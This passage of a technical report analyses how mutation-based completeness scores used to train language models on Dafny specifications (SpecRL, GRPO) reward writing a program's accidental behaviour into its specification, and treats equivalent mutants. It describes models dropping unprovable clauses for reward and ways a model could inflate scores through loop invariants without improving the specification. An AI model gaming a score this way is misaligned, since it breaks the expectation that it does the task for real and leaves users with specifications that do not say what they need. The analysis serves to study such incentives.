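Rounding matters in some programs and not in others. A binary search can use either element when its range has two middle ones, but in a tax calculation the direction of rounding may be a legal rule. One task in the benchmark by Prasetya and colleagues involves expressions like ⌊ab/c⌋, where rounding down can turn a tiny floating-point error into a difference of a whole unit. GPT-4o's postcondition for this task passed every test except one that exposed the imprecision. Prasetya and colleagues comment that the postcondition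 is arguably correct if the user tolerates such errors, and that the task description did not explicitly require anything more robust.

### The case for leaving behaviour open

The queue in the last row of the table illustrates what Jones calls implementation bias. Its operations add an element, remove and return the first one, and test whether any are left. A specification can model the queue's state as the list of waiting elements, or as the list of every element that ever joined plus a count of how many have left. If a, b and c join an empty queue and a then leaves, the first model's state is [b, c] and the second's is ([a, b, c], 1).

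Both models behave identically, and Jones accepts the second as an implementation. The trouble comes from using it as a specification. The textbook's standard proof rule requires a function that recovers the specification's state from the implementation's state. No such function exists for a program that discards departed elements, because the specification retains a history that the program has thrown away. The program is correct, but the standard rule can't prove it. (Jones also gives a more general rule that can, at the price of harder proofs.)

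By Jones's test, a model is biased with respect to a given set of operations if it has two different states that no sequence of those operations can tell apart. The history-keeping model is biased because its states ([a, b, c], 1) and ([b, c], 0) both behave as the queue b, c.

Changing the operations can change the verdict. If the removal operation no longer shows the element it removes, users can't observe the order of the elements, which was essential before. They can't distinguish the queue a, b from the queue c, d, so the plain list is biased too, and a count of the elements would be enough. If users can't remove elements at all, they can only find out whether the queue is empty, so a single Boolean would be enough.

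Jones reports that when people applied this test to specifications written before its discovery, they found very few biased ones. This is some reassurance about experienced human authors, though nobody was scoring them on how many alternatives their specifications excluded.

Bertrand Meyer made a related complaint about written requirements in *On Formalism in Specifications* (1985), which lists "seven sins of the specifier". One is overspecification, which *Object-oriented requirements* (2019) defines as including an element that corresponds to features of a possible solution rather than of the problem. Meyer found an example in John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart's carefully written specification of a small text-formatting program. According to a 2016 summary of Meyer's paper, also titled *On formalism in specifications*, their text covered end-of-text characters, a detail of how certain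 systems of the time detected the end of a file.

The formatting problem also shows how hard it can be to say what counts as overspecification. The program must break a text into lines no longer than a given limit. In Peter Naur's original wording, each line is "filled as far as possible". Meyer (2018), in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements*, repeats the 1985 paper's version, which requires only that the number of line breaks be minimal. For example, suppose the text is `a b c d` and the limit is five characters, counting spaces. One break is enough, and it can come after a, b or c. Naur's wording, on its natural reading, allows only the break after c, while Meyer's allows all three. Whether Naur's version is overspecified or Meyer's is underspecified depends on whether the user cares where the break falls.

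Meyer's version is stricter than Naur's about errors. Naur's does not cover a word too long to fit on a line. Meyer's requires the program to output the text up to the point where that word reaches the length limit, and then report the error. So one can object to overspecification and still specify in detail how a program handles bad input, provided somebody has decided that this behaviour matters.

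In their textbooks on program development, Barbara Liskov and John Guttag set two conditions for a good specification. It should be restrictive enough to rule out every implementation its users would find unacceptable, and general enough to allow every acceptable one. In the notation used earlier, the first condition is A(S) ⊆ U and the second is U ⊆ A(S). Only the intended specification meets both. A completeness score estimates something like the first condition, with the program's behaviour B(P) in place of U, and does not measure the second.

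The specification of seL4, an operating-system kernel, is a well-known example of deliberate looseness. *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites seL4 as a system with machine-checked refinement, meaning a proof that the implementation does only what a more abstract specification allows. The abstract specification is nondeterministic, so it can allow several results and leave the choice to the code. For example, the real scheduler uses priorities to choose the next thread, but the abstract specification allows it to pick any thread that is ready to run, or to let the processor idle.

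Leaving the scheduling policy out of seL4's abstract specification keeps the specification short and allows the policy to change without affecting it. But nobody can prove from the abstract specification alone that an urgent thread runs before a less urgent one. To prove later that the kernel prevents one part of a system from learning another's secrets, the seL4 team had to remove much of the specification's nondeterminism, because a choice left open could depend on a secret.

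### The case for fixing it

A loose specification most immediately limits what can be proved about callers, because Dafny's proofs about them can use only what the specification states. In Jones's method, larger specifications quote the postconditions of smaller operations, so they inherit any looseness. A missing guarantee at the bottom can therefore block a proof several levels up. Huang and colleagues give this as part of their explanation for why SpecRL's stronger specifications verified more often.

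Jones accepts some extra detail for a related reason. If the designers don't yet know the full set of operations, a specification that fits the present ones too closely can make later extensions very difficult. A count is an adequate model of the queue while no operation shows its elements, but it can't support a later operation that shows who is first. Extra detail can also make a specification easier to read. The obvious way to specify the average and standard deviation of a collection of numbers is to store all the numbers. This is technically biased, since less information would be enough, but avoiding the bias means relying on subtle properties of the definitions.

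Specifications can also be too vague to describe a difference that programmers care about. ezyang (2010), a blog on programming languages, gives the example of two Haskell functions, `seq` and `pseq`. A standard mathematical account of Haskell programs treats them as equivalent, but they differ in how much control they give over the order of evaluation, and some programmers need that control.

According to Hyrum's law, named after Hyrum Wright of Google, once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its documentation promises. *Implementations as Formal Specifications*, a page of course notes from Northeastern University, gives an example from early versions of Windows. Some system calls were poorly documented, so programmers experimented to find out what the calls did. A programmer might notice that a result appeared in two machine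 registers and write code that relied on the second, although Microsoft had intended to use only the first. If a later version of Windows stopped putting the result in the second register, the program broke.

In the notes, this story is an argument against treating an implementation as its own specification, which makes every accident mandatory. But the story also shows that an accident can become a requirement without anyone writing it down. Microsoft tested major applications before each release and sometimes had to keep the accidental behaviour for those it considered important. Whether the second register was a requirement or an accident therefore depended on whose program relied on it.

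When the goal is to replace an old system without disturbing its users, such accidents may belong in the specification. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a constraint on all operating-system kernels. New mechanisms have to preserve what users can observe, and old and new code may coexist for years. Linux, for example, changed its core scheduling algorithm in version 6.6 but kept the interfaces around it. For a replacement project, U may be little larger than B(P), at least for outputs that reach users. The specification still leaves internal details open, because changing them is usually the purpose of the project.

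One can also argue that strictness is the safer mistake. Prasetya and colleagues point out that an overly strong postcondition raises a false alarm, which a developer can investigate and fix once, while an overly weak one lets a bug through. This argument is convincing when the specification is tested against independently written code, but weaker when the specification comes from the same program it is verified against. The alarm then comes only when someone writes a different program, possibly years later, when it may be hard to tell whether the violated clause was ever a requirement.

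### One function, two callers

The running example shows how the same clause can be an accident for one caller and a requirement for another. Suppose `FindMax` is part of an auction system that stores bids in the order they arrive. One caller needs the highest price:

```
method HighestPrice(bids: array<int>) returns (p: int)
  requires bids.Length > 0
  ensures  exists k :: 0 <= k < bids.Length && bids[k] == p
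  ensures  forall k :: 0 <= k < bids.Length ==> bids[k] <= p
{
  var i := FindMax(bids);
  p := bids[i];
}
```

Another needs the winner, and the rules of the auction give a tie to the earlier bid:

```
method Winner(bids: array<int>) returns (w: int)
  requires bids.Length > 0
  ensures  0 <= w < bids.Length
  ensures  forall k :: 0 <= k < bids.Length ==> bids[k] <= bids[w]
  ensures  forall k :: 0 <= k < w ==> bids[k] < bids[w]
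{
  w := FindMax(bids);
}
```

For the bids `[3, 5, 2, 5]`, the specification of `FindMax` that this report calls intended allows index 1 or index 3. `HighestPrice` returns 5 in both cases, and its proof succeeds. By a version of Jones's test, anyone who sees only the price can't observe the choice of index. The proof of `Winner` fails on its last line because Dafny has to allow for index 3. `Winner` would always return the right bidder, since the code of `FindMax` returns the first index, but Dafny can't use that fact until the specification states it.

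If `Winner` is one of the callers, the tie-break belongs in the intended specification of `FindMax`, and the mutant that changes `>` to `>=` becomes a bug instead of an acceptable variant. On the same five mutants as before, the intended specification now scores 3/4 instead of 2/4, although `FindMax` has not changed. It does not score 4/4 because it does not require -1 for an empty array. Neither caller can pass an empty array, so that value remains an accident for both of them, as the -1 in SpecRL's `Max` example would be for a user who never passes one.

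The programmer could also leave the specification of `FindMax` loose and have `Winner` look for an earlier bid of the same size after the call. This takes an extra loop and an extra proof, but it keeps `FindMax` easy to replace. If the specification included the tie-break, a new version that scans from the right and keeps the first maximum it finds would fail verification, even in a system that uses only the price. The better choice depends on how likely each kind of change is, and the code contains little evidence about that.

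A name like `FindFirstMax` or a comment about ties would be good evidence that the first index matters, and the existing callers would be better evidence. But `FindMax` on its own is consistent with both auction systems, so no analysis of its behaviour can determine which specification is intended. Choosing between them is a guess, whether the choice is made by a model given only the code or by a tool that makes mutants from it.

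A written task description helps show which behaviours are intended, but it may not settle every case. In another of Prasetya and colleagues' tasks, a program encodes a string by shifting letters and digits, replacing spaces with dashes, and leaving other characters unchanged. Some of Claude 3.7's postconditions failed only one test, whose input contained a vertical tab. The reference solution does not treat a vertical tab as a space, so it leaves the character unchanged, but the postconditions treated all white space alike and required a dash. Prasetya and colleagues concede that the description was arguably ambiguous, so only its author could say which output was wrong.

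## Why can the highest reward go to a specification that fixes every output?

In every case like the vertical tab, a mutation score counts the reference implementation's output as right and any other output as wrong. So a specification gets the best possible score by allowing only what the program does, including its accidents.

### The general argument

Suppose the reference implementation is correct and a tool generates mutants of it, none equivalent to the original. Let a be the share of mutants that are acceptable variants. The intended specification accepts these by definition and rejects the rest, so it scores 1 − a. The exact specification rejects every output that differs from the program's, so it scores 1. Both specifications are true of the program. If Dafny proves both, they get the same reward for verifying, but the exact one's total reward is higher by a times the weight on the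 score. SpecRL uses a weight of 0.50, so the difference is 0.50a.

Other specifications fit the same scheme. If a specification rejects a share w of the wrong mutants and a share v of the acceptable variants, then

score = (1 − a)w + av

The user wants w to be 1 and v to be 0, but the score goes up with both. Once a specification rejects every wrong mutant, it can score higher only by rejecting acceptable ones.

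### Ten altered outputs

Here are ten altered outputs for `FindMax`, picked by hand. As before, the user wants the index of any largest element and never passes an empty array.

| Input | `FindMax` returns | Altered outputs | Altered outputs the user would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[5, 5, 2]` | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| `[7, 7]` | 0 | 1, 2, -1 | 1 |
| `[1, 9]` | 1 | 0, 2 | none |
| `[]` | -1 | 0, -2 | 0, -2 |

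Four of the ten are acceptable, so a is 0.4. The intended specification kills the other six, and the exact specification kills all ten. With SpecRL's weights, a verified specification receives a reward of 0.50 plus half its score, so the intended specification receives 0.80 and the exact one receives 1.00.

A model doesn't have to find the exact specification in one step, because each accident pays separately:

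| Specification (all verify) | Wrong outputs rejected | Acceptable outputs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: any valid index | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.70 |
| Intended | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Intended, plus the tie-break | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.90 |
| Exact | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Odd: defined below | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0.90 |

The specification in the last row is

```
ensures  a.Length == 0 ==> i == -1
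ensures  a.Length > 0 ==> 0 <= i < a.Length
ensures  a.Length > 0 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != a[i]
```

This specification requires -1 for an empty array and otherwise the first position of some value, which need not be the largest. For `[3, 5, 2, 5]` it allows index 2, where the smallest element is. `FindMax` satisfies it, and it scores higher than the intended specification because its two accidents add more to the score than the missing requirement would. This example is contrived, and a model would probably write the maximum clause first. Still, it shows that accidents can make up for missing requirements in the score, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the important clause is there.

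The figure of 40% is also contrived, and in a real set of spectests a could be much smaller. With the training algorithm SpecRL uses, it is only partly true that the incentive shrinks as a does.

### Why a small lead can count as much as a large one

SpecRL's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), divides each answer's distance from the group's mean reward by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of eight verified answers, two exact and six intended. The mean reward is 0.85 and the standard deviation about 0.087, so the advantages are

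- exact: (1.00 − 0.85) / 0.087 ≈ +1.73
- intended: (0.80 − 0.85) / 0.087 ≈ −0.58

Training makes the intended specification less likely, although nothing is wrong with it.

Now suppose only one altered output in ten is acceptable. The intended specification earns 0.95 and the mean is 0.9625. Both distances from the mean are a quarter of what they were, but so is the standard deviation, which is now about 0.022. The advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. For k exact specifications among G answers, with all the others intended, they are

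exact: √((G − k)/k)  intended: −√(k/(G − k))

and a does not appear. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper about training recommender systems, proves the general fact that multiplying a group's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves these advantages unchanged. (It uses the version of the standard deviation that divides by G − 1, which would give +1.62 and −0.54 here. The figures above divide by G, as do Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.)

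*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises this division for a different reason, arguing that it gives some questions more weight than others depending on how widely their rewards vary. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. The advantages would then be +0.15 and −0.05 when four altered outputs in ten are acceptable, and a quarter of those values when one in ten is. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, which also keeps small differences small. Either change would weaken the push toward exact specifications but not reverse it.

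The cancellation is complete only if the group contains nothing but exact and intended specifications. Failed proofs change the picture considerably, because an answer that compiles but doesn't verify gets 0.20. Suppose four of the eight answers fail, two are exact and two are intended:

| Share of altered outputs that are acceptable | Exact | Intended | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 10 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |
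| 1 in 10 | +1.06 | +0.93 | −1.00 |

Training now reinforces the intended specification too, and with one acceptable output in ten it does so almost as strongly as the exact one.

One can work out when the intended specification falls below the average of its group. Let e, w and u be the numbers of exact, weak and unverified answers. With the rewards from the ten altered outputs, the intended specification has a negative advantage when

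0.20e > 0.10w + 0.60u

One failed proof therefore offsets three exact specifications. In a group of eight, training can make the intended specification less likely only if at least seven answers verify. Such groups can't be common on hard programs, since the trained 7B model verified about one answer in ten on DafnyComp-Spec, the benchmark of contest problems. But the programs Huang and colleagues trained on are much shorter, averaging 61 lines against 227, and presumably easier. So the pressure against intended specifications should be greatest on easy programs and late in training, when most answers verify and few are still vague.

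### When the incentive disappears

If each input has only one acceptable output, as with SpecRL's `findItem`, every altered output is wrong. In that case a is 0, and the intended specification is the exact one.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some valid input. To prove strength, the tool has Dafny try to prove that two calls to the method on the same input return the same result. Dafny uses only the method's specification, so the proof can succeed only if the specification leaves no choice of output. To prove weakness, the tool looks for a mutant that also verifies but returns a different output on a valid input. The intended specification of `FindMax` is weak by this test, because the mutant with `>=` verifies against it and returns 1 instead of 0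 for `[7, 7]`.

Silva and colleagues applied the test to 218 specifications from Dafny-Synthesis, a set of short programming tasks where people had judged whether each specification captures its task. They report that the annotators had approved 185 of the 218, and that 166 of those 185 allow a single output for each valid input. The other 19 allow more than one output for some valid inputs. Silva and colleagues treat those 19 approvals as errors, which is correct only if each of the 19 tasks has a single right answer, as they acknowledge. If some of the tasks have several, the annotators were right to approve those specifications. Either way, a unique answer seems to be normal for simple exercises, unless the annotators overlooked clauses that were too strict.

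The order of a collection is a likely exception. Silva and colleagues added nine mutation operators to MutDafny, including one that swaps the first two elements of an ordered collection and one that swaps the two halves of a concatenation. Only the new operators exposed the weakness in 8 of the 50 Dafny-Synthesis methods that the tool could show to be weak, and nearly all of these 8 cases depended on the two operators that change order. DafnyCert uses its mutants to label specifications, not to train models, but a training reward that used the same operators would favor specifications that fix the order, whether or not the task needed it.

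A specification can fix the output for every valid input and still leave the outputs for invalid inputs open. DafnyCert ignores inputs outside the precondition, so it counts a specification of `FindMax` as strong if it requires a non-empty array and includes the tie-break. In SpecRL, the same specification earns only 0.90 on the ten altered outputs, because it does not fix the output of -1 for an empty array.

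The incentive also disappears if the tool uses only mutants that are wrong by the user's standard. Without the four acceptable outputs in the example, the intended and exact specifications both score 6 out of 6 and earn 1.00. But then the reward doesn't favour the intended specification either, so it would not correct a model's existing tendency to fix ties.

A cap on the reward works the same way, as long as the intended specification reaches it. Re:Form's subset reward meets this condition when the stored reference is the intended specification, but if the reference already includes the tie-break, the intended specification gets no subset reward. The intended specification can also fall short of a pass mark on the mutation score.

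The extreme case is the equivalence score, which *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a benchmark metric. A program and its specification pass only if Dafny proves that the program meets the specification and that the specification determines the program's output. There is no partial credit. The exact specification of `FindMax` could pass, but the intended one fails. *VeriEquivBench* adds a separate step that translates the specification back into ordinary language so that the user can confirm it. A user who read "returns the first of several equal maxima" could object that "first" was never needed, but the specification would fail the equivalence score without it.

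### Harder proofs as a brake

The comparison so far assumes that both specifications always verify. In practice, an extra clause is one more thing to prove, and a failed proof lowers a model's reward by far more than specifying an accident can raise it.

Let p be the probability that the intended specification verifies and q the probability that the exact one does. An unverified candidate that compiles gets 0.20, so the expected rewards on the ten altered outputs are

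intended: 0.20 + 0.60p  exact: 0.20 + 0.80q

The exact specification pays if q is at least 0.75p. If the intended one verifies 80% of the time, for example, the exact one has to manage 60%. For other shares of acceptable variants, the break-even ratio is

q/p = 1 − 0.625a

With one acceptable output in ten, the exact specification must verify about 94% as often as the intended one. So a matters after all once proofs can fail, and accidents that few mutants touch may not be worth the risk. (This calculation compares expected rewards and ignores the small effect that each answer has on its own group's mean and standard deviation.)

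The need to prove a specification discourages fixing some accidents more than others. Fixing the -1 in `FindMax` takes almost no proof effort, since the value appears on the first line of the body. The tie-break needs one extra loop invariant, that every element before index i is strictly smaller than `a[i]`. A model that can prove the maximum clause can probably prove that too. The proof is harder when a program finds a shortest route through a network and several routes are equally short. Proving that the result is one of the shortest is standard, but proving which one it is requires following the order in which the program explored the network. A model might avoid that work by restating the algorithm in the specification, which can make the proof easy again.

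Decent evidence supports the general claim that more detailed specifications are harder to prove. When Yan and colleagues added the subset reward to Re:Form, specifications became stronger and the verification rate fell slightly. Zeng and colleagues had a model turn problem descriptions into specifications that left nothing out, but they obtained verified ones for only about 7% of the problems and had to supply weaker versions that would pass. Yang and colleagues found that proofs are less likely to succeed as the thing to be proved gets more complex. But most of this detail came from the tasks, and none of these experiments compared a specification with and without an accident.

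SpecRL's stronger specifications, however, verified more often, apparently because they helped the proofs of callers. Specifying an accident can help in the same way. In the auction example, `Winner` verifies only if the specification of `FindMax` guarantees the first index. If a model specifies both methods for a single reward and includes the clause about ties in `Winner`, specifying the tie-break in `FindMax` makes verification more likely. The tie-break is then no longer an accident, because a caller relies on it. If no caller relies on an accident, specifying it can only add to the work of verification.

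### The strongest postcondition

The specification at the top of the scale is called the strongest postcondition in program logic, a notion associated with Edsger Dijkstra. It describes exactly the states a program can end in when it starts from a given precondition. *Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications* (2025) builds it, for code without loops, by following each path and joining the results with "or". For `FindMax`, whose loop would need separate treatment, the result has the same clauses as the exact specification. Either the array is empty and i is -1, or the array is non-empty and i is the first index of a maximum.

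*Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) calls a program deterministic if its postcondition is a function, so the strongest postcondition of such a program leaves no choice of output. This strongest postcondition also implies every other postcondition that is true of the program from the same starting states. If one specification implies another, it rejects everything the other rejects, so it can't score lower on any set of mutants. Among specifications true of the program, the strongest postcondition therefore always has the highest score, whichever mutants the tool picks. Even with better mutants, the intended specification can at most tie with it.

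In program logic, a program is correct if its strongest postcondition implies the specification, which is normally written independently of the program's behavior. Giving the highest reward when the two coincide means treating a description of that behavior as the best statement of what the program should do.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It has already clearly happened with specifications, when the Re:Form models dropped clauses they couldn't prove because only verification earned a reward. The completeness score discourages such omissions, but it can also reward clauses that specify the program's accidents. Among specifications that people or models not trained on the score write, most differences in the score probably come from missing requirements, so it is a useful guide to quality. Training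 pushes models toward the highest scores, where the remaining differences may come mostly from accidents.

### From incentive to behaviour

This shows that such scores create an incentive to write a program's accidents into its specification, but someone still has to measure whether models trained on these scores do so more often.

A model can be rewarded only for things it tries, but rare attempts may be enough. Models sometimes write postconditions that are too strong without such training, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in an example from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026). SpecRL samples eight answers per program in each of 20 passes over the data, or 160 in all. A model that specifies a particular accident in 1% of its answers has about an 80% chance of doing so at least once. If that answer verifies and the other seven in its group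 are intended specifications, its advantage is +2.65. However, SpecRL includes a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and a habit learned on a few programs may not carry over to others.

Results from a similar reward suggest that such incentives do shape behaviour, though not uniformly. Wang and colleagues trained models to write both programs and specifications, and gave a correct but slow program half the reward of a fast one. While fast programs were rare, slow ones had a positive advantage and spread, reaching 67.4% of the 27B model's correct programs. As fast programs became common, the advantage turned negative and the share of slow ones fell to 0.4%. The intended specification of `FindMax` could likewise replace weaker specifications at first and then be replaced by the exact one. But with the same reward, 30.4% of the 9B model's correct programs were still slow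 at the end of training. That model solved fewer problems, so there were fewer fast programs to outscore the slow ones.

Wang and colleagues found this by checking which kinds of answers sampled during training had received positive advantages. They used the same method to set the reward for specifications that merely restate an algorithm. With a reward of 0.1, these specifications had a negative average advantage in every kind of group, but with 0.3 it would have been positive in groups where no answer passed every check. One could do the same for SpecRL by sorting its verified answers according to whether they fix a tie, an order or a value for bad input, and checking whether those that do became more common during training.

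## What do equivalent mutants do to the score?

The argument that an exact specification gets the highest score depended on every mutant behaving differently from the original program on some input. But mutation tools also produce equivalent mutants, which behave identically to the original, so no specification can reject them without rejecting the original too. Equivalent mutants distort the score differently from acceptable variants, and a method that removes one kind often leaves the other.

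### One edit, three outcomes

This function returns the largest value in an array, where `FindMax` returned its index:

```
method MaxValue(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < a.Length {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

Suppose a tool changes `>` to `>=`. On `[3, 5, 2, 5]`, the mutant reaches the second 5 and assigns 5 to `m`, which is already 5. The result is the same for every array, so the mutant is equivalent. The same edit has other effects in `FindMax`:

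| Function and user | Effect of `>=` | Kind of mutant |
|---|---|---|
| `MaxValue`, any user | assigns the same value again | equivalent |
| `FindMax`, for a user who wants any largest element | returns the last tied index, not the first | acceptable variant |
| `FindMax`, for an auction that gives ties to the earlier bid | names the wrong winner | real fault |

Whether a mutant is equivalent depends only on the two programs and the allowed inputs, so a tool can sometimes work it out from the code. Telling the other two kinds apart requires knowing the task.

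*Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) uses three conditions to explain why a mutant is equivalent. To expose a mutant, a test must reach the altered code, the altered code must change the program's state, and that change must reach an output. In `MaxValue`, a tie sends the mutant down a different branch, but both branches leave `m` with the same value, so the change does not reach the output. In `FindMax`, the branch stores a different index, which the method returns.

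Equivalent mutants also occur in production code. In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu mutated the verified code of the Diem Payment Network, a system of smart contracts. One function sets a tracked balance to 0 if a withdrawal is greater than or equal to it, and otherwise subtracts the withdrawal. Changing `>=` to `>` doesn't affect the result, because subtracting a withdrawal equal to the balance also gives 0.

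### Why no tool can find them all

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, a non-trivial property of what the program computes. The post *Equivalent, Redundant, Trivial and Stubborn Mutants* (2016) cites the theorem to explain why there is no general test for equivalence. A short construction shows that no such test exists even for single edits and for programs that always terminate, as verified Dafny programs do.

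Pick any program Q, and let `T(n)` return true if Q stops within n steps. `T` always terminates, since it simulates only n steps. Now consider a function of n with this body:

```
if false && T(n) { return 1; }
return 0;
```

Replacing `false` with `true` gives a mutant that returns 1 for some n if Q ever stops, and always returns 0 if Q runs forever. The mutant is therefore equivalent to the original program exactly when Q never stops. An algorithm that could always recognise equivalent mutants would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

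If two terminating programs are not equivalent, trying every input in turn will eventually find one where their outputs differ, but if they are equivalent, the search never ends. Finding one such input therefore proves that a mutant is not equivalent, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is.

Many equivalent mutants are easy to recognise. Kushigian and colleagues judged that the program's syntax tree, types and constants would be enough for a tool to identify 32% of the ones they found. Only 25% required reasoning about objects in memory. They wrote ten simple rules, one of which recognises that a loop counting up from 0 in steps of 1 behaves the same with `i < n` as with `i != n` when n is a length. The rules caught 63 of 215 known equivalent mutants, or 29%, while two methods that compare compiled code caught 3% and 5%. FormalBench uses these rules as its filter.

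### How common they are

Kushigian and colleagues classified 1,992 mutants from seven open-source Java projects by hand, which took more than 160 hours. They estimate that between 1.84% and 5.24% of a project's mutants are equivalent, with a median of 2.97%. The share in their sample was higher, at 11% (215 mutants), because they oversampled mutants that the projects' tests had not killed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) cites a study in which manually checking 1,230 mutants took six person-months.

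*Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2024) found language models effective at identifying equivalent mutants, but they can also write them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes mutants and another looks for equivalent ones. Some of the mutants were equivalent because the first model had only added comments.

Equivalent mutants are much more common among survivors than among all mutants, so even a rate of 3% can matter. If a share e of all mutants is equivalent and a share κ is killed, then a share e / (1 − κ) of the survivors is equivalent. With e = 5% and κ = 80%, a quarter of the survivors are equivalent. This share rises as a specification improves, because it kills more of the non-equivalent mutants. For the exact specification, the share is 100%, provided the verifier finds every proof.

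*MutDafny* has the best data on survivors in Dafny. Its tool has 40 mutation operators, which are rules for making small edits. Thirty come from tools for other programming languages, and the other ten are based on a review of 1,475 likely bug-fix commits in Dafny projects. On 794 programs, it generated 118,458 mutants:

| Outcome | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed verification (killed) | 76,517 | 64.6% |
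| Verified (survived) | 30,459 | 25.7% |
| Invalid program | 10,996 | 9.3% |
| Timed out | 486 | 0.4% |

The average program had a mutation score of 82%, excluding invalid mutants and timeouts. Of the surviving mutants, 11,035 were in methods with postconditions. The researchers picked 24 files at random and checked all 284 such survivors in them by hand. More than half (157) were equivalent mutants, and so false alarms. Another 77 revealed a weak specification, and the researchers could not reach a conclusion on the remaining 50.

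If those files are typical, about 6,100 of the 11,035 survivors are equivalent, or roughly 5% of all generated mutants. This is close to the top of the range for Java. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out equivalent mutants in methods without postconditions and any that failed verification.

The 77 revealing mutants exposed only five weak specifications, all of which lacked something essential. The specification for inserting a value into a search tree required the result to be a valid tree, but not to contain the value. Three list specifications allowed an empty list as the answer. However, the study had no category for acceptable variants, so a mutant that returned the other index in a tie would have had to count as revealing a weakness or go into the unresolved group.

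### What they do to a training reward

An equivalent mutant that no specification kills lowers every score by the same factor. If E of M mutants are equivalent and the tool fails to remove them, each score is (M − E)/M times what it should be. This factor largely cancels in SpecRL because its training algorithm rescales the rewards within each group.

The five mutants of `FindMax` show the effect. Suppose a system combined them with SpecRL's weights, and that a group contained one weak, one intended and one exact specification, all verified:

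| Mutants counted | Weak | Intended | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four non-equivalent ones: reward | 0.625 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| All five, including the equivalent one: reward | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| Advantage in both cases | −1.07 | −0.27 | +1.34 |
| Only the two real faults: reward | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Advantage with only the real faults | −1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 |

Adding the equivalent mutant changes all the rewards but none of the advantages. Removing the two acceptable variants raises the intended specification's advantage from −0.27 to +0.71. So for this kind of training, filtering out equivalent mutants mostly saves computing time, while filtering out acceptable variants changes which specifications the model learns to write.

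The cancellation is only approximate if the group also contains an answer that fails to verify, because that answer's reward of 0.20 does not depend on the mutants. With one such answer added, the intended specification's advantage goes from +0.37 to +0.39 when the equivalent mutant is included, and the exact specification's goes from +1.23 to +1.18.

Equivalent mutants matter more when the score is compared with a fixed pass mark. If two of ten mutants are equivalent, no specification can score above 80%, so none can reach a pass mark of 90%. The checkpoint-assertion method avoids this problem because it uses only mutants that fail at least one test, which an equivalent mutant never does.

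Equivalent mutants also cause trouble when a system shows a model the surviving mutants and asks for a stronger specification. The model can't succeed if the survivor is equivalent, and if it is an acceptable variant, the model can succeed only by ruling out a program the user would accept. Both kinds look the same in the feedback, as programs the specification failed to reject.

### How an equivalent mutant can be "killed"

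The cancellation depends on every specification letting the equivalent mutant through. That may not happen if the tool counts a failed proof as a kill, because a proof also relies on loop invariants, which someone wrote for the original loop. One set of invariants for `FindMax` is

```
invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
invariant 0 <= i < k
invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < k ==> a[j] <= a[i]
```

With these invariants, the original program verifies against the intended specification, but the equivalent mutant, which starts at `k := 0` instead of `k := 1`, does not. The mutant returns the right answer, but `1 <= k` is false when the loop begins, so Dafny reports an error. With `0 <= k <= a.Length` and `0 <= i < a.Length` as the first two invariants, both programs verify. The intended specification therefore scores 3/5 with one set of invariants and 2/5 with the other.

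In a system like SpecRL, the model writes the invariants as well as the specification. If such a system counted failed proofs as kills, a model could raise its score in two further ways without improving the specification:

- It could pair the weak specification, which allows any valid index, with the invariants above. The mutant that finds a smallest element would then fail on the last invariant and count as killed, although the specification allows what it does. Callers would gain nothing, since Dafny doesn't let them use a method's invariants.
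- It could pair the intended specification with an invariant saying that everything before index i is strictly smaller. The `>=` mutant would then fail, and the model would earn credit for the tie-break without putting it in the specification.

The second case is less harmful than true overspecification, because another programmer could replace the loop and its invariants together. But in both cases the score measures the proof rather than the specification. SpecRL avoids this problem by evaluating only the precondition and postcondition on altered outputs.

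Whether such kills are errors depends partly on definitions. *MutDafny* counts invariants as part of the specification, so by its definition a mutant rejected because of an invariant is legitimately killed. FormalBench's looser rule also counts "unknown" results as kills. Le-Cong and colleagues report that most "unknown" results in their experiments occurred because the specification lacked details the verifier needed. If the same is true of mutants, leaving out such details can raise a completeness score.

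Ji and Xu warn that outdated invariants can also hide real gaps in the specification. When a faulty mutant fails both its tests and its proof, the proof may have failed only because of an outdated invariant, and the specification alone might have allowed the fault. To check, someone has to write new invariants for the mutant and retry the proof.

### Using tests as a referee

Ji and Xu built a tool called FAST to decide what a surviving mutant means. Their idea is that the specification, the code and the tests all come from the same requirements, but ideally from different people, who are unlikely to make the same mistake. FAST therefore runs the project's tests on each mutant as well as verifying it:

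| Verifier | Tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Fail | The specification has an unintended gap |
| Accepts | Pass, and run the altered code | The gap is intended |
| Accepts | Pass, but never run the altered code | Undecided |
| Rejects | Pass | The tests may be incomplete |
| Rejects | Fail | Nothing to report |

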